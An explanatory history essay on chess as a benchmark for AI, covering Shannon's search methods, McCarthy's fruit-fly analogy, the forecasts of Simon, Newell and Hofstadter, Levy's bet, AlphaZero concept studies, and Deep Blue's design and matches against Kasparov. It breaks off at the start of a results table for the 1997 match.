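# Chess as a Test of Machine Intelligence: From the Drosophila Analogy to Deep Blue and the AI Effect

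## Why AI researchers chose chess, and the fruit-fly analogy

For about half a century chess was the best-known test of machine intelligence. Mathematicians proposed it in the 1940s, when hardly any computers existed, and it held its place until May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used the game in two ways. Some treated chess skill as a proxy for intelligence, which they could not measure directly. Others treated chess as a model organism, like *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds fast. Chess is useful as a proxy only if skill at it goes along with intelligence, but to serve as a model organism it only has to be easy to learn from.

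### Chess as a test of thought

People associated chess with the mind long before computers existed. In 1770 the Hungarian engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton with a human player inside, and its owners exhibited it for 84 years. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built the first machine that really played, though it could manage only the ending of king and rook against king. The historian Ensmenger (2011) links the later appeal of chess computers to this old fascination and to the reputation of chess as the highest intellectual accomplishment in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*

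Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) granted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with more significant problems, such as translating between languages or making logical deductions. Chess was a good place to start because its rules define the allowed moves and the goal exactly, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine.

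Shannon also chose chess because most people suppose that playing it skilfully requires thinking. A machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon did not predict which they would choose, although Ensmenger takes him to imply that a chess-playing computer would simply count as intelligent.

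### How a chess program searches

In principle, a machine could play perfect chess without judgement. Every game must end, so the machine could follow each line of play to a win, loss or draw and work backwards to the best first move. Shannon showed that this would take far too long. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10<sup>120</sup> lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

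A practical program looks only a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and then scores the resulting positions with a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's.

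Minimax is the rule that turns scores into a choice. Suppose a program can play move A or move B and looks two plies ahead. After A, the opponent's two possible replies lead to positions worth +3 and +1 to the program. After B, they lead to −2 and +9. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A is worth +1, B is worth −2, and the program plays A.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as plain minimax with less work. After scoring A at +1, the program turns to B and examines the reply worth −2 first. B can now be worth −2 at best, whatever the other reply leads to, so the program abandons B without examining the +9. If the +9 had come up first, the program would have had to examine both replies. Good ordering saves work because a single good reply is enough to refute a bad move. With perfect ordering, 30 moves per position and a search six plies deep, the program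 scores about 54,000 positions, compared with 729 million for plain minimax.

Shannon, writing before alpha-beta existed, distinguished two designs. A Type A program examines every move to a set depth, and he expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move even at a microsecond per evaluation. The program would also stop at its set depth in the middle of an exchange, and score the position as a queen ahead when the opponent was about to recapture. A Type B program follows forcing lines until the position settles down, and examines only moves that pass a preliminary test of promise, with checks and captures ranked high. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in the example Shannon reproduced, a master considered just 44 positions. Even so, Shannon did not want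 a strategy "in our own image". Because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognition, he thought they should rely more on brute calculation than people do, with a little selection to help.

Type B programs dominated early work, but they sometimes discarded good moves. In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997), a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, acknowledged that programs played better after about 1969, when programmers stopped discarding moves in advance and let the computer try them all. According to Ensmenger, researchers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0, a program that combined minimax with alpha-beta, won the Association for Computing Machinery's championship in the early 1970s. From then on, faster computers made programs stronger without any new ideas about chess. However, Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most current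 programs as closer to Type A with some Type B features, and McCarthy learned that even Deep Blue discarded some moves deep in its search.

### Kronrod's fruit fly

The comparison with fruit flies goes back to Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who ran the computing laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The main source is McCarthy, whose accounts differ on the date. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) credited Kronrod to the best of his recollection. He said Kronrod "may have used it" against physicists who complained about computer time being used for a mere chess match. This was "probably in 1966", during a year-long match by telegraph between Stanford and the Moscow institute. *AI as Sport* gives the date as 1965, without qualification.

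The history of the match may explain the two dates. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Kronrod challenged McCarthy during a visit to the Soviet Union in 1965, but the four games began only after an arrangement at the end of 1966. If Kronrod was defending that match, the later date fits better. Moscow won 3–1, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Alexander Kronrod*. Ensmenger writes that the physicists' complaints eventually led to Kronrod losing his post. Ensmenger also finds the first printed use of the analogy in a 1973 article by William Chase and Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer.

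McCarthy took up the phrase because he too had critics, who urged him to leave chess for something useful. In the 1989 talk, he imagined someone in 1910 giving the same advice to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who made the fruit fly the standard animal of genetics. The adviser would tell Morgan to work on elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that a generation of flies takes two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle, and they cost little to feed.

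In *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, McCarthy (1982) argued that chess was useful for research because programs could easily be compared with people and there were many problem positions with known answers. He added that chess calls on only some of the mechanisms of general intelligence. That would make it a bad choice as the sole experimental domain, but AI had turned out to be a difficult science, and it helped to study the mechanisms separately. McCarthy therefore treated chess as a way to study parts of intelligence rather than as a proxy for the whole. In his view, a program could become world champion and teach nobody anything if its methods did not carry over to other problems.

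### Racing *Drosophila*

McCarthy thought that something like this was happening. In the 1982 note, he had already complained that most chess programmers had sporting or commercial motives and often published no papers. In 1989 he repeated the complaint directly to the programmers, at a conference that followed the world computer chess championship in Edmonton. Funders did not help. A manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, once agreed with McCarthy that a student's chess program contributed to pattern recognition in general, but then asked that the dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support.

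McCarthy made the famous version of the complaint in June 1997, a month after Deep Blue's victory, in *AI as Sport*, his review of a book on computer chess for *Science*. He compared the field to what genetics would have been if geneticists had spent their efforts since 1910 on breeding racing *Drosophila*. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy had three specific losses in mind, all of them methods that people use at the board and that he expected programs to need for harder problems:

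- **Selecting moves.** People look only at the promising ones. Early programs did too, until computers became fast enough to try all 40 or so.
- **Carrying over refutations by analogy.** An early Soviet program that had found a move to be bad would skip the analogous move in a parallel position, unless something there rehabilitated it. Later programs dropped this and rejected the same moves millions of times over.
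- **Splitting the board into parts.** People often work out the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately, then ask how they interact. Chess programs never acquired this. McCarthy proposed imagining chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares, where people would play almost as well as before and programs could not search deeply.

He had not always held the last of these views. In the 1989 talk, he said that people treat a chess position as a whole, whereas dividing the position into parts is vital in the board game Go.

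The same talk contains McCarthy's best worked example, an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 doctoral thesis. Only the two kings and a white pawn on f6, two squares from becoming a queen, can move. White wins by walking the king around the left of the pawns and capturing a black pawn on e6. Berliner had argued that a program searching five plies would miss this plan and play the king to e3. On the morning before the lecture, McCarthy asked some of the championship's entrants to try the position. Every program solved it in 3 to 20 seconds by brute force, using a transposition table, which stores positions already scored.

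A person needs much less search. Black's king must stay near enough to stop the f6 pawn, which leaves it eight squares. White's king can walk to c5 in five moves, and it makes no difference which of the eight squares Black chooses along the way. From c5 the king needs at most three moves to reach d6 and then at most two to capture on e6, for a total of at most ten. If White's king started on h3, the total would be 14 and a search would have to go eight plies deeper, but a human player would find the problem no harder.

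McCarthy wanted to formalize this reasoning with what he called condensed move trees. One branch of such a tree can represent the whole walk to c5 while Black stays within the eight squares, and a side branch covers the case where Black strays and the pawn advances. He expected some programmers to reply that people also use brute force, through the brain's unconscious parallel processing. He allowed that parallel pattern recognition might suggest the plan, but checking the plan does not require it.

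The example shows that people and programs solved the problem differently. It is weaker evidence that the difference put the programs at a disadvantage, since they all found the win within seconds. McCarthy himself pointed out that with so few movable pieces, only a small set of positions can arise, which is when a transposition table works best.

Some researchers did use chess in the way McCarthy wanted. His student Barbara Huberman (later Liskov) wrote a program in 1968 for three elementary endgames. From a given position, it searched for play that would lead, against every defence, to a position it counted as better, without scoring positions independently. McCarthy concluded from this that chess books teach a way of comparing two positions in such endings, more than a procedure.

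Ensmenger gives a historian's account of why this kind of work stayed marginal. He argues that the choice of an experimental organism is never neutral. Working with fruit flies favoured the study of heredity over embryology. Chess had tournaments and numerical ratings, which rewarded methods that won in the short term, and minimax suited those incentives very well. It was easy to program (one 1976 version fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory), it kept working when programmers modified it, and it improved with each generation of hardware. A field under attack for its failed promises could point to steady, measured progress. But in Ensmenger's view, the result was a narrow research programme that produced little fundamental theory about computation or people.

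Type B programs lost ground partly for sociological reasons, but also because they blundered. Whether little came of computer chess depends on what one hoped for. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, credits it with advances from heuristic search to massive parallelism. Those are real gains in engineering, though not the insight into thought that McCarthy had hoped for.

### AlphaZero as an experimental animal

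When chromosome mapping became routine, geneticists found a second use for fruit flies by bringing in wild varieties to study populations. Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that computer chess "had no such second act", but that judgement now looks wrong.

In late 2017 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe how a neural network starts with random moves, plays millions of games against itself and adjusts its parameters based on the results. Training for chess took about nine hours. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined 60 thousand positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, because its trained network steers the search towards promising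 moves.

AlphaZero thus returned to selective search, this time guided by learned judgement. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) had predicted that "factors of thousands and even millions in search efficiency await us", and AlphaZero's thousandfold drop in positions examined is at the low end of that range. The drop in computation is smaller, since each evaluation requires running a neural network on specialized processors. McCarthy's claim that splitting the board was absolutely necessary for Go held up less well. AlphaZero mastered Go with the same general algorithm it used for chess, and its designers built in nothing about the game beyond the rules.

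In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial for *Science*, Kasparov (2018) wrote that the chess fruit fly was "back under the microscope". He was not a neutral judge, since he admitted he was pleased to see a program with a dynamic style like his own. The program's win over Stockfish could also have been just another gain in playing strength, rather than a sign that chess was useful to research again. Researchers have since given his claim stronger support by studying the inner workings of trained chess networks.

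McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether they could predict human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. They could predict many of them, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its better play.

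If a network holds ideas that people lack, people may be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The researchers chose chess because it has centuries of recorded human knowledge to compare against and ratings that measure skill. These reasons are close to the ones McCarthy gave in 1982.

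They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for the sparsest vector *v* (the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries) that satisfied *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. They kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. It was teachable if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on fresh examples after training on examples of the concept. It was new if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the vector better than patterns from human games did. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest.

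Each grandmaster first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, the natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

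| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, where a correct answer was AlphaZero's move. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. The grandmasters may also have learned only to expect strange moves. The researchers checked for such a general effect in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on randomly chosen positions, which improved it much less, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

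## Two forecasts about chess: Simon and Newell in 1957, Hofstadter in 1979

Two well-known forecasts treated championship chess as a milestone toward thinking machines. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs together, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program made only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Deep Blue's win in 1997 came thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline and contradicted Hofstadter's prediction.

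### The address of 1957

Simon gave the address on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the society's journal printed it the next year. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) explained their joint authorship with a line from Genesis, saying that the voice was Jacob's but the hands were Esau's.

Simon and Newell argued that operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions, had dealt only with problems that people can state in numbers and solve by a known, feasible procedure. Most decisions executives face do not meet these conditions. People handle them with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but do not guarantee a solution, and Simon and Newell believed that computers could now use heuristics too. Chess suits the argument because its rules are exact but no computer can search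 every line of play to the end.

The blog Conversable Economist reproduces long passages of the address, including Simon's four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
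4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

Simon then said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Earlier in the address he had warned that there were still very few successful examples. The best documented was the Logic Theorist, a program he and Newell had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw to find proofs of theorems in logic. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that "a competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting. The evidence on chess was much thinner. One program played a fair game of checkers, and Simon said that several others "know the rudiments of chess".

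### Chess skill as selective search

The chess prediction was therefore based more on a theory of how people play than on results. Newell, Shaw and Simon set out the theory in 1958 in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. If one could devise a successful chess machine, they wrote, one would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the line to Simon and Chase in 1973, but it comes from this earlier paper.) Strong players examine very few positions, so their skill must lie in knowing which ones to examine. A program with the same skill would not need a fast computer, and it would also serve as a theory of human thought. On this view, the predictions about chess and psychology would either both succeed or both fail.

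Their own program was an early Type B design, organised around goals. According to a 1973 description by Paul Rushton and Tony Marsland, reproduced in Chess Programming Wiki's *NSS Chess Program*, the program first picked out and ranked the goals that mattered in the position, such as keeping the balance of material or controlling the centre. Each goal had its own move generator, which proposed a move only when there was a positive reason for it. The program followed each proposed move until the position was "dead", meaning that no goal called for further moves, before giving it a value. It played the first move whose value passed a set threshold, or the best one it had found if none did.

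That last rule is an example of what Simon called satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He had developed the idea to explain how people in organisations usually make decisions, and the rule applies it to choosing chess moves.

The program never became strong. Rushton and Marsland reported that it was not developed as far as later programs, although working through it by hand suggested that, at least in the opening, it would choose moves for reasons like a chess player's. The popular story that it beat a secretary who had learned the game an hour earlier is doubtful at best, because the program ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC and not, as in the story, on an IBM 704. Simon and Newell had some evidence that a program could imitate a player's reasons, but almost none that imitating them would win games.

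### Bellman's objection

Richard Bellman, the RAND mathematician who had introduced dynamic programming, wrote to the journal within months. In *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), he advised anyone who wished to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country to follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions."

There was a serious complaint about language behind the joke. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words meant when applied to machines. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) wrote that Bellman had charged them with being "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and they answered each charge in turn. They said they had not explained the terms because they meant exactly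 what the terms mean when applied to human behaviour.

This reply made the forecasts bolder than necessary. Simon and Newell could have predicted a chess champion and left open whether it would think. They claimed that it would, so a machine that won by an unhumanlike method would confirm their prediction of a champion but undermine their reason for making it.

### Levy's bet

The ten years ran out in 1967, when the best programs were still playing in amateur tournaments, but some AI researchers were still optimistic. In August 1968, at a party during an AI workshop in Edinburgh, John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was then earning £895 a year and had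 recently beaten one of the better-known American programs with little trouble. He thought McCarthy was a great expert on AI who did not realize how difficult chess was.

Donald Michie, the party's host and the founder of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT later offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy declined because he thought it unfair to Papert. Papert then joined for £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, put in another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that any program to beat Levy would be one that Michie had helped to develop.

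McCarthy's circle still hoped to win by something like human planning. *Towards a New Chess Program* (1971), a memo in his computer files, begins by saying that beating Levy in 1978 would take "a more scientific approach" than any group had brought to the 1971 computer championship. It proposes explicit planning near the top of the search. Features of the position would suggest goals, and special searches would test whether those goals were feasible.

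The serious challenger descended from Chess 4.0, whose programmers had tried generating only plausible moves and grown deeply dissatisfied with that approach. In a passage quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they say they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". A later version, Chess 4.7, played Levy in Toronto in August and September 1978, running on a Control Data mainframe. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, winning the match 3½–1½.

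McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. Kozdrowicki did not, as Levy wrote in a letter to a computer chess newsletter, reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy won another five-year bet in 1984, but in 1989, eleven years later than McCarthy had predicted, he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue.

Levy was a better forecaster than his opponents, but he too was wrong about what computers could not do. In the mid-1970s he bet a group of programmers that they could not make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly within a year, and won $100. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the programmers of the Soviet champion program Kaissa, and about a year later he owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch. Ken Thompson had heard Levy's claim in a hotel bar, did the arithmetic in his room, and saw that a computer could work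 out the whole ending in advance and look up the answers. Levy objected that the ending took too many plies, but he was thinking of a program that had to look ahead during the game, which a program using Thompson's table did not need to do.

### How the four predictions fared

The chess prediction effectively came true in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. Deep Blue never held the official title, but Simon and Newell had allowed for the possibility that the rules would bar computers.

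The ten years also passed without a clear success in mathematics. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP did not discover the theorem, since people had already formulated it.

The prediction about music is the hardest to score because it depends on critics. In the 1990s David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces in the style of Bach that some audiences mistook for Bach's own. This is not quite the same as winning critical acceptance for original work, but it is much more than Simon and Newell had in 1957.

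In **psychology**, the change came late but was extensive. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe its slow start even at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder favoured the new approach. In the mid-1960s the centre's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the centre had run no simulations of thinking. Psychologists came to accept the approach from the late 1970s on, once they had personal computers. Most theories in psychology are still not programs, but many psychologists now describe the mind as processing information, and the second half of the prediction, about "qualitative statements", is loose enough to cover a good part of their work.

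### Simon's defence

Simon twice looked back on the chess prediction. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a *New York Times* story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports what he said in February 1996, after Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov. He admitted he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. He added that Deep Blue also discarded useless possibilities, so it mixed brute force with selectivity much as people do, but in a different ratio.

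By September 1998 Simon was less apologetic. When the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed to ask where the prediction was published, Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He said he would make them again in the equivalent position, "and for the same reasons".

Simon can fairly claim to have been right about the direction of events. A forecast in 1957 that computers would never do these things would have been much further from the truth. But he gave every prediction a ten-year deadline, and none had clearly come true by 1967. Without the deadline, the chess prediction is only that a computer would eventually be champion, which is much easier to get right.

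The phrase "for the same reasons" is harder to defend. Simon expected a champion soon because programs were beginning to search selectively, as people do, but two years earlier he had conceded that programs did not reach that level this way. Even judged by what was known in 1957, the forecast had weak support. The evidence was a handful of programs that could play rudimentary chess, and Bellman objected at once that the claims went too far. AlphaZero later restored some of the case for selective search, but it still examined far more positions than any person could.

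### Hofstadter's speculation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter recalled that people had at first expected a computer champion in ten years, and that ten years later the day still seemed more than ten years off. He offered this as evidence for Hofstadter's Law: things always take longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's Law into account.

Hofstadter's own forecast comes in a list of ten "Questions and Speculations" about AI, which he described as personal opinions that might change. He predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. There might be programs that could, but they would have general intelligence and be "just as temperamental as people". If you invited one to a game, it might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

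The joke rests on an argument that runs through the book. Hofstadter took from de Groot's research the idea that a master sees a position in meaningful groups of pieces, and that bad moves don't occur to a master, just as illegal moves don't occur to an amateur. He concluded that playing at the highest level depended on perception and insight, and so required real intelligence.

Hofstadter thought real intelligence, in turn, needed the ability to "jump out of the system", meaning to stop following a task's rules and look at the task from outside. The book opens with a puzzle in which the reader tries to turn one string of letters into another by fixed rules. A person who keeps failing will eventually wonder whether it can be done, while a machine can keep applying the rules forever. Hofstadter also mentions a weak program at a Canadian tournament that resigned hopeless games instead of waiting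 for checkmate. It could leave the game, in a sense, but only by following its programmers' instructions about when to resign.

The last step in the argument is that nobody can confine this ability to one subject. A mind that can ask whether its plan in a game is any good can also ask whether chess is worth playing. A program that could only play chess could therefore never become champion.

Deep Blue refuted the first part of this argument by reaching championship strength without seeing the board as a master does. It did not test the rest, because it never needed to jump out of the system and so provides no evidence about whether a machine that could do so would get bored.

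Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also separated the forecast from the idea behind it in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov won the 1996 match. Davis considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved", because a program built on "the narrowest possible principles" could already beat almost anyone. Deep Blue could not answer questions about what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis also thought the match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about stepping outside the system, because Kasparov had done this to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses.

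Kasparov's success was weak support for that second verdict, and it lasted only until the following year. Davis had anticipated this, writing that the essential point would remain even if a later program defeated a human opponent's ability to abstract within a chess match. That may well be true, but it means giving up chess as evidence. Showing that the ability to step back is as valuable as Davis believed requires tasks where narrow programs do badly.

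### One assumption, two errors

Simon, Newell and Hofstadter all assumed that a machine would have to think somewhat as people do to play champion chess, but they disagreed about how hard such thinking would be to program. Simon and Newell believed they had already begun to program it and concluded that a champion machine was near, while Hofstadter expected no champion until machines had general intelligence. Both forecasts were wrong because the shared assumption was wrong. Hofstadter had also broken Bellman's rule and made a prediction that a single machine could refute.

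General-purpose language models, which can discuss poetry, now allow a more direct comparison. In August 2025, eight of them played a knockout tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science platform. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the games and estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok 4's at about 800, both typical of casual players. Models have improved a great deal since, so those figures are probably too low for the models of late 2026. A model that can run other software can also use a chess engine to choose its moves, as a person can.

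Hofstadter had the order wrong, however strong general programs become at chess on their own. Specialized chess champions came decades before programs that could talk about poetry, and those later programs were at first weak players that would play when asked.

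## Deep Blue against Kasparov, and Kasparov's later judgement

Deep Blue could only play chess, and Hofstadter had said that no such program could ever beat everyone. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and other graduate students had built its forerunner, Deep Thought, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell in 1989 to build a machine that could beat the world champion in a match at tournament speed. Garry Kasparov won the first match in 1996, lost the second in 1997, and revised his opinion of the machine over the next twenty years.

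### How the 1997 machine chose a move

Deep Blue usually played its first moves without calculation, from an opening book of about 4,000 positions that its grandmaster advisers had chosen by hand. Beyond the book, a summary of 700,000 master games biased it towards moves that strong players had favoured. For endings, it had tables giving the exact result of every position with five pieces or fewer, like the table that Ken Thompson had used to refute Levy. These figures come from *Deep Blue*, a paper that Campbell, Hsu and their colleague Joseph Hoane published in 2002.

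For most other moves the machine had to search, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains how. The hardware was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, or nodes. Each node controlled 16 chess chips of Hsu's own design, which made 480 in all. A search of 12 plies went as follows:

1. One node, the master, searched the first four plies in software and arrived at about a thousand positions.
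2. All 30 nodes divided up these positions and searched four plies further, which multiplied the number by another thousand.
3. The chips searched the last four plies and scored the positions they reached.
4. The scores passed back up the tree by minimax, with alpha-beta pruning to save work, and the machine played the move with the best score.

Because the twelfth ply might fall in the middle of an exchange, each chip continued past it with a "quiescence search", in which the side to move could either capture something or accept the score as it stood. The search ended when the captures ran out or one side accepted. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four extra plies can multiply the work by a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by two to four.

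To score a position, a chip first made a quick estimate. When the estimate was close, the chip ran a slower evaluation that added up the values of many positional features. According to the 2002 paper, there were more than 8,000 of these features, compared with about 6,400 in the 1996 machine. If one side had just lost a queen for nothing, positional features could not make up the difference, so the chip usually skipped the slower evaluation. This saved a lot of time, because a program that tries every move spends much of its effort on terrible ones. In a typical 12-ply search, 60% to 90% of positions were out of balance by more than a pawn.

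People did most of the tuning. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, played many positions against the machine and filled notebooks with its mistakes, and Hoane then turned his notes into code. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, gives one of Benjamin's examples. When an exchange of pawns would open a file for a rook, Deep Blue always made the exchange too early. The fix was to give the rook credit for standing on that file even before it was open, so the program no longer gained anything by exchanging early.

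Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could in theory have reached about a billion, but Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell gives a range of 100 to 200 million, depending on the position. At 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, Deep Blue could search nearly 40 billion positions per move.

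### How far it was brute force

Deep Blue's core method can fairly be called brute force. Its basic search was Shannon's Type A, and it depended on far more calculation than any person could do. But after losing in 1996, when Kasparov found and exploited gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, Hsu's team decided to put as much adjustable knowledge on the chip as they could and to treat speed as secondary. Hsu thought more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

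Deep Blue also searched some lines much more deeply than others. The software examined less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth, so it could be highly selective without slowing the machine down. It followed forcing lines to about 40 plies when the ordinary search reached about 12, as Shannon had wanted a Type B program to do. McCarthy mentioned in a footnote to *AI as Sport* that Deep Blue also discarded some moves deep in the tree, another Type B feature, but he did not say to what extent.

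Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, tried to separate the effect of speed from that of knowledge. He gave Deep Blue's positions to Fritz, a commercial program with about a thousandth of the power. Fritz chose the same move 80% of the time within a minute or so, and most of the rest after six to eight hours. It never found about 1% of the moves, and Friedel concluded that Deep Blue's programming explained the difference. His test does not quite establish that, because eight hours of Fritz at a thousandth of the speed is equivalent to only about half a minute of Deep Blue. Deep Blue may still have found those moves by searching deeper.

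### The first match and the repairs

Kasparov had once treated chess as a proxy for almost everything else. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying in 1989, after he beat Deep Thought, that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought was impossible.

Deep Blue won the first game of the match in Philadelphia in February 1996, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at tournament speed. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for Time, Kasparov describes the machine pushing a pawn to a square where he could take it. The sacrifice broke up his pawns and somewhat exposed his king, but Deep Blue had no visible way to win the pawn back by force. Kasparov would have considered the move himself, but he believed that computers counted material and could not judge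 such long-term effects. He wrote that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table.

Later he learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would recover the pawn six moves on, so in its calculation the pawn was not a sacrifice. Kasparov asked whether a move is intelligent if a machine makes it for completely different reasons than a person would, and left the question open. For the rest of the match, he avoided giving the machine anything concrete to calculate. After four games the score was level. Early in the fifth he offered a draw, the IBM team declined, and he won that game and the next to take the match 4–2. Horgan interviewed the team three weeks later for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, and Campbell defended the decision, saying that against a world champion, if you are not losing, "you might as well play it out."

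For the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed with new hardware, and Hsu revised the chip to recognize more features. He also made the weight of each feature adjustable in software, and the team changed weights between games in 1997. Benjamin joined full-time in August 1996, and three more grandmasters worked on the openings during the last two months. The team also tried to adapt Flash, a program that finds similar genetic patterns, so that Deep Blue could recognize a resemblance to an earlier master game and borrow the master's idea. This was close to the reasoning by analogy that McCarthy had wanted from programs. The team gave up because a difference on a single square could change a position completely, and they never found a usable definition of similarity.

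### The match of May 1997

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May in a Manhattan office tower, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser.

| Game | Kasparov's colour | Result | Score (Kasparov–Deep Blue) |
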